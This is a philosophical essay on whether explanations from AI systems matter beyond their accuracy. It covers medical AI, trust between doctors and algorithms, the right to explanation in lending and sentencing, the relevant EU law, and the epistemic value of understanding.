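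Fok and Weld also think it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the advice. They are right about the maze, where a valid path shows that the advice is correct however the AI found it. Their view is less convincing for the system that recommends biopsies because of a mark left by a scanner. A radiologist who hears about the mark can discount the recommendation, but she might accept a plausible, invented explanation about white specks. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious mismatch of this kind, but it can expose bad reasoning only if it gives the system's real reasons.

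Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the details of the case and the system's prediction. The explaining program uses only those details and that prediction, so its output cannot add information about the patient. The ideal reasoner also knows how every combination of details relates to the outcome. Real doctors do not know this, and they overlook things, so the theorem leaves room for explanations to give them extra evidence. On this analysis, explanations help only because people cannot get everything from the scan unaided.

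The theorem does not apply to an adviser who knows something about the case that the recipient doesn't. A colleague who has examined the patient may mention a lump that isn't in the notes, and even an ideal reasoner would learn from that. Human advisers often give reasons of this kind. A program whose only input is the file on the doctor's screen cannot, although it may point to a line she skipped.

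Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues also estimated that perfect use of each patient's details in one medical task would improve decisions by about a quarter, on their scoring scale, over treating every patient alike. Every type of explanation they tried fell far short of that gain when used alone, though showing a similar earlier case was more informative than listing influential features. To get more of it, a doctor would have to go back to the X-ray with the explanation in mind, which is roughly what checking reasons means.

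### Whether patients do better

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a less accurate system can be better for patients if doctors can interpret it. They borrow London's phrase to suggest that always favouring the more accurate black box may also be a "lethal prejudice". An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly, and people treat an algorithm's output differently from their own judgement. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which users kept rejecting an algorithm after watching it perform well, especially when they were experts in the field or found the algorithm opaque.

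An interpretable system could lead to more correct decisions than a more accurate black box if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time by themselves and are no better than chance at picking when to follow a system. If they get a black box that is right 90% of the time but follow it in only 60% of cases, they end up right 84% of the time. If they get an interpretable system that is right 87% of the time and follow it in 95% of cases, they end up right a little over 86% of the time.

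Doctors may also want something other than the most accurate verdict. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious regions of an image, since they would examine those regions themselves. One said "it doesn't have to be very accurate". For that job, knowing why the system picked a region may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

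The argument from doctors' reluctance is sound, but it only concerns getting doctors to use a system, and a misleading explanation that persuaded them would work just as well until the errors mounted up. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the reluctance might be a prejudice, but reply that designers would have to take it into account anyway. A hospital could also try to change it by training doctors. London would disagree with this argument less than the reversed slogan suggests. London allowed for simpler models whose benefits make up for the lost accuracy, and the trials London wanted would include in their results the patients whose doctors ignored the black box. Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, interpretable system. They mention a study with citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy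 in healthcare than in other fields.

Lim and colleagues make a case that depends more directly on the reasons. In what they call critical engagement, a doctor assesses why an AI made its recommendation and then decides whether to change her own mind. In their first example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and finds that people of that ethnicity have a higher genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her plan. Lim and colleagues admit that this patient would have done equally well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque AI. But by checking the AI's reasons, she could have caught a rare mistake about ethnicity, had there been one, and she learned something she can use with other patients.

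The formulas don't capture that second benefit because they treat s and b as fixed. A doctor who keeps learning from good reasons will get better at catching bad ones, and her own judgement will become a better fallback. If she instead defers to a black box for ten years, both skills may decline. Researchers can also learn from reasons. Lim and colleagues mention an AI model whose predictions for some cardiac arrest patients turned out to depend on creatinine, a substance that doctors measure to check kidney function. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients should get a form of life support.

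Lim and colleagues contrast this with a doctor who disagrees with a very accurate black box. She can stick to her own plan, which is probably worse for the patient, or abandon it without knowing what was wrong with it. They think she loses some of her integrity if she abandons it, since she acts against her own convictions. That seems odd if she is convinced that the black box is right more often than she is, because her considered judgement is then that she should follow it, even though she can't explain her mistake.

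The hardest objection to Lim and colleagues' view concerns reasons that nobody can assess. In an example they take from Muralidharan and colleagues, an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man named Hal, and the explanation is largely that he likes badminton. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton may stand for an active life, so Hal's doctor could use the explanation to start a conversation about what he values. But an active life could just as easily be a reason for chemotherapy, since fitter patients often tolerate it better. If the doctor can make sense of the reason whichever treatment the AI recommends, she will accept it whether the advice is right or wrong. The explanation therefore gives her no evidence about the recommendation, though the conversation with Hal may still be worth having.

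Checking also takes time. Lim and colleagues cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived cut the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. They accept that critical engagement may not be worth the delay in an emergency, and do not claim that hospitals should always prefer transparent systems.

### Whether this is only reliability measured more finely

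Someone who thinks a proven record is enough can accept every calculation so far, because the 95% is itself a success rate. A hospital could collect a thousand diagnoses whose reasons passed a particular doctor's check and count how many were right. Passing the check would then be one more way to sort cases, like the patient's age or the type of scanner. According to this reply, reasons are not a separate ground for relying on an adviser, because they only let people measure reliability in a narrower group of cases.

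This is correct as a claim about probability, and people who regard reasons as evidence can accept it. But it changes whose reliability is at issue. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that explaining an AI's output to a user does not make the AI any more accurate. It can only make the AI and its user more reliable as a pair, which they call a dyad. The 95% depends on this doctor. If a colleague who catches only 30% of the wrong advice checks the same adviser, the advice that passes is right 84% of the time. Nobody could work out either figure from the adviser's record alone.

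Hospitals seldom have a track record for the doctor and the AI as a pair either. Ferrario and Loi note that testing the pair on large amounts of data is harder than testing the AI alone, and that hospitals are unlikely to show patients the results, since a bad score would stigmatise the doctor and the institution. They conclude that explainability can stand in for that record. It can do so only if explanations lead doctors to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, which also has to be measured.

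The reply is weakest where the reasons prove the answer. Suppose a stranger says that 8,051 is not a prime number because it is 83 times 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the stranger is right, even if the stranger has been wrong about every other number. In the formula, s is 1, so advice that passes the check has a 100% chance of being right for any r above zero. A defender of records can correctly say that the recipient now depends on her own arithmetic being reliable, but this concedes that she didn't need the stranger's record.

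The reply succeeds only by counting every process that leads to a true belief as a kind of reliability, and it is hard to think of any evidence that this would exclude. The more substantial claim was that a patient can stop looking for evidence once she knows how often her adviser is right. That claim fails whenever she, or somebody acting for her, can check the reasons well enough to improve the decision. Most patients cannot do this themselves, so in practice the benefit depends on a second expert.

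### Whether checking reasons is still trusting

Someone who relies on advice because its reasons have passed a check may not be trusting the adviser. Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on someone or something with little or no monitoring. In the full form of trust, people forgo monitoring because they believe the adviser is trustworthy. A doctor who rarely checks an AI's output because she knows its error patterns well has this kind of trust. A doctor who thinks the AI is useful but supervises it closely does not, although she relies on it and may get better results.

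So explanations would add to a doctor's trust in an AI only if they gave her good reason to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi think they rarely do, because using an explanation properly is a form of monitoring. In their example, an experienced dermatologist disagrees with an AI about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors like him, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then asks which parts of the image influenced the AI most and finds that they are nowhere near the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation helped the patient by giving the doctor a reason to distrust the AI in this case.

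The patient, by contrast, relies on the doctor and the AI together, and she can reasonably monitor that pair less if the doctor is good at catching the AI's mistakes. Ferrario and Loi conclude that members of the public can trust AI in medicine only if they can trust some of its users not to trust it completely. This is only an apparent paradox, because the patient is trusting the pair, while the doctor is trusting the AI alone.

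Checking someone's reasoning may justify trusting them later. A senior doctor might read a trainee's reasoning closely for the first hundred patients, find it sound, and then stop. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations contribute to future trust in an AI only by helping developers improve it, and that tests of the improved system, not the explanations, then justify monitoring it less. This underrates the senior doctor's evidence. She can judge the trainee's reasoning today, while some outcomes take years to appear. She can also tell a well-reasoned right answer from a lucky guess, so she may learn more from a hundred cases with explanations than from a hundred scored only on their outcomes. Like any test, her check provides good evidence only if it is done well.

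*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) examines what happens after trust has formed. To benefit from a system's explanations, a doctor has to keep reflecting on them. To trust the system, in Nguyen's sense, she has to put questions about its reliability out of her mind. According to the paper, nobody can take both attitudes to the same system at once, so an employer who demands both is asking for the impossible. The paper also describes a clinician who helps to develop a tool and is more likely to stop questioning it because she believes it suits her needs. If that is common, the people who know enough to check a system well may be among the first to stop questioning it.

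If the doctor in the first example comes to trust her adviser and reads the reasons only half the time, she catches 40% of the wrong advice instead of 80%. With a fallback that is right 70% of the time, her overall accuracy drops from 90% to 85%. If she stops reading the reasons, it drops to 80%, the same as the adviser's accuracy.

Questioning someone and trusting them unquestioningly conflict less when the two attitudes concern different things. A doctor can question whether a colleague's diagnosis follows from the blood results without questioning whether the colleague reported the results honestly. She usually has to trust some things to check others. But this does not help much if she must keep asking whether each recommendation is right, because unquestioning trust would let her stop asking that.

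*Attitudinal Tensions* suggests having one person scrutinise the explanations and another rely on the system. A patient who trusts her doctor to check an AI's reasons already has such an arrangement, but she cannot see whether the doctor still reads them. A hospital could find out by occasionally including wrong advice with faulty reasons in training exercises and recording how often each doctor catches it.

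## The view that an adviser owes reasons

In 2009 the city of Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a statistical model for evaluating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complicated and its developer owned the details, so the fired teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had been fired. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had colleagues among them, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case to argue that people have such a right. Bax's question would still make sense if the model had identified exactly the right teachers to fire.

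Some philosophers think that people are owed an explanation of any decision that seriously affects them, even if the explanation would not change how likely the decision is to be right. This differs from a doctor's wish to check an AI's reasons, because the doctor can reject the AI's diagnosis, while a fired teacher has no say in whether the city follows the model.

### What people expect of those they trust

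Baier's account of trust suggests why a good prediction might not be enough for trust. After somebody has poisoned food in a local shop, people may still have to buy food there. They can count on new security guards to deter poisoners, but they are then relying on their fellow shoppers' fear rather than on the good will that Baier's kind of trust requires. Such trust usually involves leaving something one values in another person's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if he meant well. The parents will want him to explain why he did it, and his excellent record of keeping children safe would not be an explanation.

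A failure of this kind can let someone down without betraying them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives the example of an author who promises a journal a paper. She lets the editor down if she misses the deadline, but betrays the editor only if she sends the paper to a rival journal. When experts fail people who trust them, the failure is often more like the missed deadline. A patient can therefore complain that a careless doctor let her down, and ask for an explanation, without accusing the doctor of betrayal.

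Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, argues that good will is too vague an idea to separate trustworthy people from the rest. On Jones's account, someone is trustworthy toward you in some area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that you are counting on her as a compelling reason to act. People can control a river with embankments, but it cannot take into account that they live beside it, as other people can. Someone who acts only from fear or self-interest may do what you need for years without being trustworthy in this sense. Jones discusses the merchant Trifonov in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who makes money with an army officer by using army funds. The officer has a good record to go on until his posting ends, when Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

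On Katherine Hawley's account, you trust someone to do something when you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to meet that commitment. She need not have any particular motive for meeting it. You distrust her when you believe she has the commitment but do not rely on her to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of a colleague whose lunch you have come to count on sharing. If she brings no lunch one day, you go hungry, but she has not broken your trust, because she never committed to feeding you. If you had both planned to eat together, you could reasonably expect an apology.

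These accounts need a further step to establish a duty to give reasons. For Baier and Jones, the adviser's motives matter, and stated reasons are one way to discover them. A patient would think less of a doctor who chose a drug for the commission, even if it was the right drug. For Hawley, advisers owe reasons if they have committed themselves to giving them. Doctors make this commitment when they ask for informed consent, but a mechanic who promises only to have the car running by Friday does not.

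### An adviser that cannot answer for itself

A black box seems to fail all three tests. It lacks good will and cannot treat a patient's dependence on it as a reason to act, as Jones requires. It has also made no commitment, so on Hawley's account the patient can neither trust nor distrust it. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, concludes that people can rely on AI systems, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust them. If a system's mistake killed a patient, it would make little sense to blame the system, and people would instead blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley worries that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, they will have to defer to it, and patients will depend for important judgements on something that cannot owe them anything.

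Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. *Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023) points out that if people reserve trust for agents, they also limit their ability to distrust machines. But they lose little except the use of the word "distrust". A patient can still refuse to rely on a program that has twice missed her tumour, and she can distrust the company that sold it, although it does sound strange to tell her that she cannot distrust the program itself.

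Hatherley's argument is a reason to keep somebody in charge who can answer for the advice, but not to prefer an AI that explains itself to one that doesn't. A program that explained every diagnosis perfectly would still have no motives and could not take the blame, while a doctor who says very little may have good will.

Institutions can also answer for an AI tool. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, recommends making the whole social and technical setting around AI trustworthy, instead of concentrating on the system. A hospital can promise to test a black box every month, apologise when it fails and compensate the people it harms. Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group rather than just rely on it, but a patient could instead trust the consultant who approves her treatment. If she asks why the consultant follows the black box, its record may be an excellent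 reason. But the consultant could give that reason to every patient, and the patient may want an answer about her own case.

### A right to explanation

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns what crime he is accused of or how the court works, and in the end two men kill him. He cannot follow rules he does not know, and he cannot show that the court has made a mistake. Vredenburgh says that he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to tell decision-makers what one wants from the rules, to plan around existing rules, and to hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness.

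Vredenburgh uses a theory of rights on which people have a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others, such as courts and welfare offices. The argument applies to human officials as much as to algorithms. *Explanation and agency* (2022) also treats the two alike, arguing that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand, but no special right to one when a machine makes the choice.

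Vredenburgh asks only that institutions state their main rules, the reasons for them, and what people generally need to do to satisfy them. They need not trace how an algorithm reached a particular result. For example, the Australian government looked for overpaid welfare benefits with an algorithm that assumed people earned their income evenly over the year. A fruit picker might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The algorithm would credit her with 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, and the government could demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to. If she were told the rule, she could see the mistake without looking at any code.

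Evidence of unfairness may not be a good substitute for an explanation. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests. After a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family to do this. If an employer told one of them only that it had rejected her for her credit score, she might see nothing to object to. If it also told her that it treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, she could question whether they are.

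Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that cases where only an explanation would help are too rare and scattered to support a right. In other cases, they say, an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to get, or not the best way to give people what they want from it. An auditor who compared the Australian debts with payslips could have found the problem for everyone at once, whereas a right to explanation would leave each person to find it for herself. But someone has to think of running the audit, and complaints from people who know the rule are a good way to prompt one.

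The content of Vredenburgh's explanations may also fail to serve their purpose. An institution may make a decision with a complicated algorithm and explain it with a simpler one that approximates the first. In a Jotwell review of work by Babic and Cohen, Nicholson Price points out that such an explanation may be plausible without being the real reason. A prisoner who is given one after being denied parole cannot be sure what to change before the next hearing.

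### One loan, refused twice

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan on which she would default, so the bank is right to refuse. If a black box makes the decision, the bank can tell her only that her application failed. Now suppose the bank reaches the same decision by an equally accurate method that it can explain. It can tell her that the new loan would raise her repayments to 45% of her income, and that its limit is 35% because borrowers above that level default much more often.

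The explanation lets her plan, because she can work out that she has to cut her monthly repayments from €900 to €700, perhaps by clearing a credit card or buying a cheaper van. Without it, she might spend a year saving money that doesn't affect the black box's decision. General advice on managing money would help only partly because, as Vredenburgh notes, a lender may reward one way of becoming a better risk and not another.

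The explanation also lets her check the decision. The bank made no mistake in her case, but the black-box refusal gives her no way to know that. A neighbour refused because the bank had mixed up two people's debts would have received the same letter. She can reasonably want to be able to distinguish her case from the neighbour's, even though her own appeal would fail.

Suppose that an independent auditor assures her the black box was right, and that she never wants to borrow again. She no longer needs to plan or to check. A defender of the view can still say that the bank has used its power over her without justifying itself to her. But a loan officer could put that right by truthfully telling her that her repayments would have been too high. This would justify the refusal without explaining it, since the black box may have refused her for other reasons. If this satisfies her, she needed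 an answer from somebody responsible rather than an account of the algorithm.

The officer's justification should not satisfy her if the black box penalised her for being a woman, even if the justification is true and she would have defaulted. Only the actual reason for the refusal would reveal the wrong, and lenders may not look for it. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acting as lenders with the help of an AI were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This is an argument for giving borrowers a right to reasons instead of leaving it to lenders to ask.

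An accurate explanation can also fail to justify a decision. Suppose a bank discovers that its black-box model refused a loan applicant because she filled in the form in capital letters, and that people who do so default more often. If the bank tells her this, she will know exactly why she was refused, but she may feel worse treated than before. Writing in capitals predicts default, but it isn't something she should have to answer for. So the view has to require reasons that the bank could defend to her, and not only openness about the system.

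### Patients who want to take part

Medicine has its own version of this demand in the ideal of patient-centred care, where doctor and patient share information and reach decisions together. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that black-box AI conflicts with this ideal. If an AI becomes more accurate and knowledgeable than any doctor, they say, doctors will have an obligation to follow it, other things being equal. They imagine a patient named Mary. A neural network uses hundreds of variables to estimate that she has a 92% risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. No expert can explain the result, so when Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only point to the network's track record.

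In a second example, the network ranks surgical removal of both breasts as the treatment most likely to work, and gives hormone treatment, which Mary would prefer, a low chance of success. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each but cannot explain why hormone treatment ranks so low. Bjerring and Busch think Mary cannot make an informed and rational decision without that explanation.

That depends on what the missing reason is. If hormone treatment ranks low because many women stop taking the tablets, the reason would be extra evidence about Mary's case, since she might rightly think her own chances are better if she knows she would keep taking them. If it ranks low because tumours like hers do not respond to hormones, the reason would not change her odds. It might make it easier for her to accept the operation, and it would let her follow the discussion. Those are real benefits,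 but she could decide rationally without them, just as people can sensibly take an umbrella because of a weather forecast without being able to explain the probability of rain.

Bjerring and Busch also reply to London's point that much of ordinary medicine is opaque. A doctor may not know how a blood test works, but there is usually an expert who does. Even if nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can tell the patient the age, sex and ethnicity of the people who took part in its trials. A network, by contrast, may have combined education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy in a way that makes no sense to anyone. A hospital can also describe the patients on whom it tested the network, which weakens the contrast, but it cannot tell Mary which of her own characteristics produced the 92%.

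### When better results outweigh reasons

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should want more than an accurate system. A person usually makes the final decision, and may rely on the system too much or too little. Institutions also improve by correcting their mistakes. Someone who accepts the facts in her file but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was.

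A less accurate model can leave fewer people wrongly without a loan if it gives them reasons they can contest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and all of them would repay. A black box wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 500 people. A transparent model wrongly refuses 8%, or 800 people, but gives them reasons they can contest. If 300 of the 800 win their appeals, the two systems leave equally many people wrongly without a loan, and if more than 300 win, the transparent model leaves fewer. This assumes that nobody successfully appeals against the black box, and it leaves out applicants who would default but win a loan on appeal.

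Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results after all these effects, the argument from results no longer counts against it. But Buijsman also collects other objections from several philosophers, who argue that people should be able to steer their own lives and that those with power over others should exercise it legitimately. On this view, it matters whether people can influence a decision themselves, even if the outcome would be the same.

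Cordasco and Véliz doubt that the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right. An explanation is useful only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some fields decision-makers have to discover what to look for as they go along, and Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring such explanations there would make decisions worse. They think institutions may still owe explanations for other reasons, including legality and fairness. Their argument may still apply to the van loan, even though a bank can fix a repayment limit in advance, because banks use machine learning partly to discover signs of risk that nobody had thought of.

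Vredenburgh's test, that the loss from requiring reasons must be tolerable, explains why the right should be stronger in some places than others. In Hinton's example, requiring reasons would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred patients, and few people would call that tolerable. Unlike a defendant, who cannot choose another court, Hinton's patient can also choose her surgeon. If she knowingly picks the black-box surgeon, she has given up an explanation for a better chance of living, and nobody has wronged her.

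Institutions can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing what they use the AI for. Buijsman thinks the decision has to be explainable, and that a person can often explain it without explaining the AI. One health insurer let an AI approve claims when its score was high enough. Employees judged all other claims without AI help and could explain any rejection. People whose claims succeeded had nothing to contest. In another example, an AI suggests possible causes and further tests for a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors make the diagnosis from the test results.

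A bank could adopt the insurer's arrangement and let a black box grant loans but never refuse them. The woman who wanted a van would then get her reasons from a loan officer. The bank would lose some accuracy if its officers were worse than the black box at judging the difficult cases, and they might lean towards refusal because they would know that the black box had not approved the applicant.

### What courts and legislators require

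The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced the question in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report in which the COMPAS program rated him a high risk of reoffending. The program's developer kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

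The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about the program's limits, including its secrecy. The judge therefore owed Loomis reasons, but the company did not. This resembles Buijsman's solution, except that Loomis never learned the reason for whatever the score added to his sentence. If it added nothing, because the judge's other reasons were enough, the score was unnecessary.

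European law gives people more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, so that she could contest the decision.

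The court added that a complicated formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the answer. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* (Tech Policy Press) argues that a right to explanation is feasible only with models that people can interpret, because after-the-fact explanations of other models are too unreliable for contesting decisions. The court's suggestion partly avoids this problem, since a bank can rerun a black box with lower debts in the woman's file and tell her truthfully whether it would have approved her. She could plan with that information, but she still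 wouldn't know why her debts should count so heavily.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more than fully automated decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most of those that assess creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a risk score counted heavily against her and that her repayments were too high, even if nobody could say how the model arrived at the score.

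Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Lawyers could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from those duties, but it relies on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, an applicant refused by an algorithm has a stronger legal basis for requesting reasons under the GDPR than under Article 86.

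## The view that understanding is worth having for itself

A borrower can use a bank's reasons to plan or to appeal, but people often want to know why even when they have no such use for the answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates describes a guide who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa but does not know the way. Travellers who follow him will arrive just as surely as if he knew, so it is puzzling that people value knowledge above correct opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the modern debate back to this dialogue and reports a newer suggestion that understanding, rather than knowledge, has the special value.

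### The swamping problem

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the puzzle its best-known modern form. Suppose two machines make espressos that taste the same, but one makes good espresso nearly every time and the other usually makes something undrinkable. You have no reason to prefer the cup from the reliable machine. As *Challenging the Swamping Premise* (2007) explains, Zagzebski thinks beliefs are similar, so a true belief gains no value from being produced by a reliable process. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of being true seems to swamp any value that reliability might add.

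Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, makes the general point that adding a valuable property to something already valuable does not always make it more valuable. For example, if you want chocolate, it helps to hear that a shop probably sells it, but once you know that the shop sells it, the probability no longer matters.

Someone choosing an adviser or a coffee machine still needs to know about reliability, because she has not yet seen the results. But if reasons matter only as evidence that advice is right, the argument applies to them too. A patient who knows that her treatment worked needs no more evidence that it was a good choice. If she still wants to know why it worked, she must want something besides evidence.

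### What understanding is supposed to add

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that makes blood clot less easily, and her doctor tells her not to start eating a lot of spinach. She believes the doctor, and the advice is right. A second patient also understands that spinach contains vitamin K, which the body uses to make clotting factors, and that warfarin works by interfering with that process. She can work out for herself that kale and some vitamin tablets might cause the same problem.

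In a 2003 book, Kvanvig argued that understanding like hers has a value that reliably produced true belief lacks. In his view, the value comes from grasping how pieces of information fit together, which takes more than each piece being true.

Duncan Pritchard bases a similar conclusion on the value of achievements, which he thinks are worth having for themselves. An archer achieves something by hitting the target through skill, but not if the wind blows the arrow there. Knowledge is not always an achievement, because people can get it from others with little effort. In Pritchard's example, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy knows why the house burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why it burned down. To understand why, he would have to grasp the connection himself.

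Reliabilists, who explain knowledge in terms of reliable ways of forming beliefs, have answers to the swamping problem. Pritchard, in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, associates the theory above all with Alvin Goldman. Goldman and Erik Olsson argued that someone who has a true belief from a reliable source is more likely to get further true beliefs of the same kind. The cup from the good machine is no better than the other cup, but the machine's owner can expect another good one tomorrow. Kvanvig objects that this advantage depends on what happens later. If the machine breaks permanently after one cup, the advantage disappears, although nothing about that cup has changed. Goldman and Olsson also suggested that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake because those processes regularly lead to something good.

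A reliabilist can also deny that understanding has a different kind of value from true belief. The second warfarin patient may be better off than the first only because she has more true beliefs, including ones about kale and vitamin tablets. We can test this by giving the first patient an app that correctly answers every question about her diet and warns her about things she might not think to ask about, such as vitamin tablets. She would then be as accurate and as safe as the second patient, but Pritchard would say that she still lacks an achievement. That seems right, but it does not show that the achievement is worth much, and few patients would accept a higher risk of a stroke to get it.

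### Authorities who replace your reasons

Zagzebski's espresso argument has encouraged philosophers to look beyond reliability, but her later account of epistemic authority (authority over what to believe) requires a great deal of deference. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If you judge conscientiously that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out yourself, that person is an authority for you on the matter. The authority's belief should then replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

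The argument for replacement is that weighing brings back errors that the authority would have helped you avoid. Take a doctor who is right 70% of the time and an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If she always defers, she is right 90% of the time. If she sides with herself in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 80% of the time. The adviser may also have already considered her reasons, in which case she would be counting them twice.

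People make a similar mistake in guessing experiments. If a light is green three times out of four, in random order, someone who always guesses green will be right 75% of the time. Many people try to follow the pattern and guess green only three-quarters of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time.

The doctor does worse by checking only if she has no knack for spotting wrong advice. A doctor who can catch most wrong advice by reading the reasons does better by checking than by deferring, so Zagzebski's condition for authority arguably fails for her. Jennifer Lackey has raised a more general worry, that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no basis for rejecting an authority's outrageous claim. Defenders can reply that an outrageous claim is evidence that its author was never an authority, but the recipient needs some of her own judgement to recognise the claim as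 outrageous.

Christoph Jäger replied to Zagzebski in a 2016 article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. Jäger thinks it strange that someone with good reasons for a belief should have to set them aside on discovering that an expert agrees. He also thinks Zagzebski's account leaves out much of what authorities are for. A good authority, whom he calls Socratic, helps people understand the subject, which they can do only by engaging with the reasons. A physics teacher, for example, would be teaching poorly if her students believed every correct formula only because she said so.

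Zagzebski can accept part of this. A student can believe a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and then study the proof to find out why it holds. Replacement concerns what her belief rests on, so she can still think about the proof. Jäger is right that she gains by doing so, but that does not show that she should trust her own assessment of the proof more than her teacher's.

### Moral advice

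Alison Hills defends the value of understanding, which a person may fail to gain by taking someone's word. Her 2009 article *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes her when the friend says that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. Suppose that it is, and that Eleanor stops.

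Hills thinks something is still missing, because an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who gives honest change because cheating would be bad for business, does the right thing without deserving moral credit. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, Eleanor should stop for that reason, but she has stopped because her friend told her to. On Hills's account, moral understanding includes being able to explain in your own words why something is wrong and to draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Eleanor might not know, for example, whether buying leather shoes is also wrong.

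Paulina Sliwa has defended moral testimony against this kind of argument. People often ask for moral advice because they care about doing right and suspect they are biased or confused, and their concern deserves credit. A sympathiser with Hills can answer that concern about doing right in the abstract is a poor substitute for concern about animals. But Eleanor may also care about animals already, and be unsure only whether their suffering outweighs the pleasure and convenience of eating meat. If her friend settles that question, she can stop eating meat for the animals' sake.

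David Enoch instead replies that if your friend is more likely than you to be right about a moral question, you expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged when you insist on deciding it yourself. It would be self-indulgent to accept that risk on their behalf so that your own action could have more moral worth. This objection seems decisive where the stakes for others are high, but Hills can still give Eleanor a good reason to keep thinking after she has stopped eating meat.

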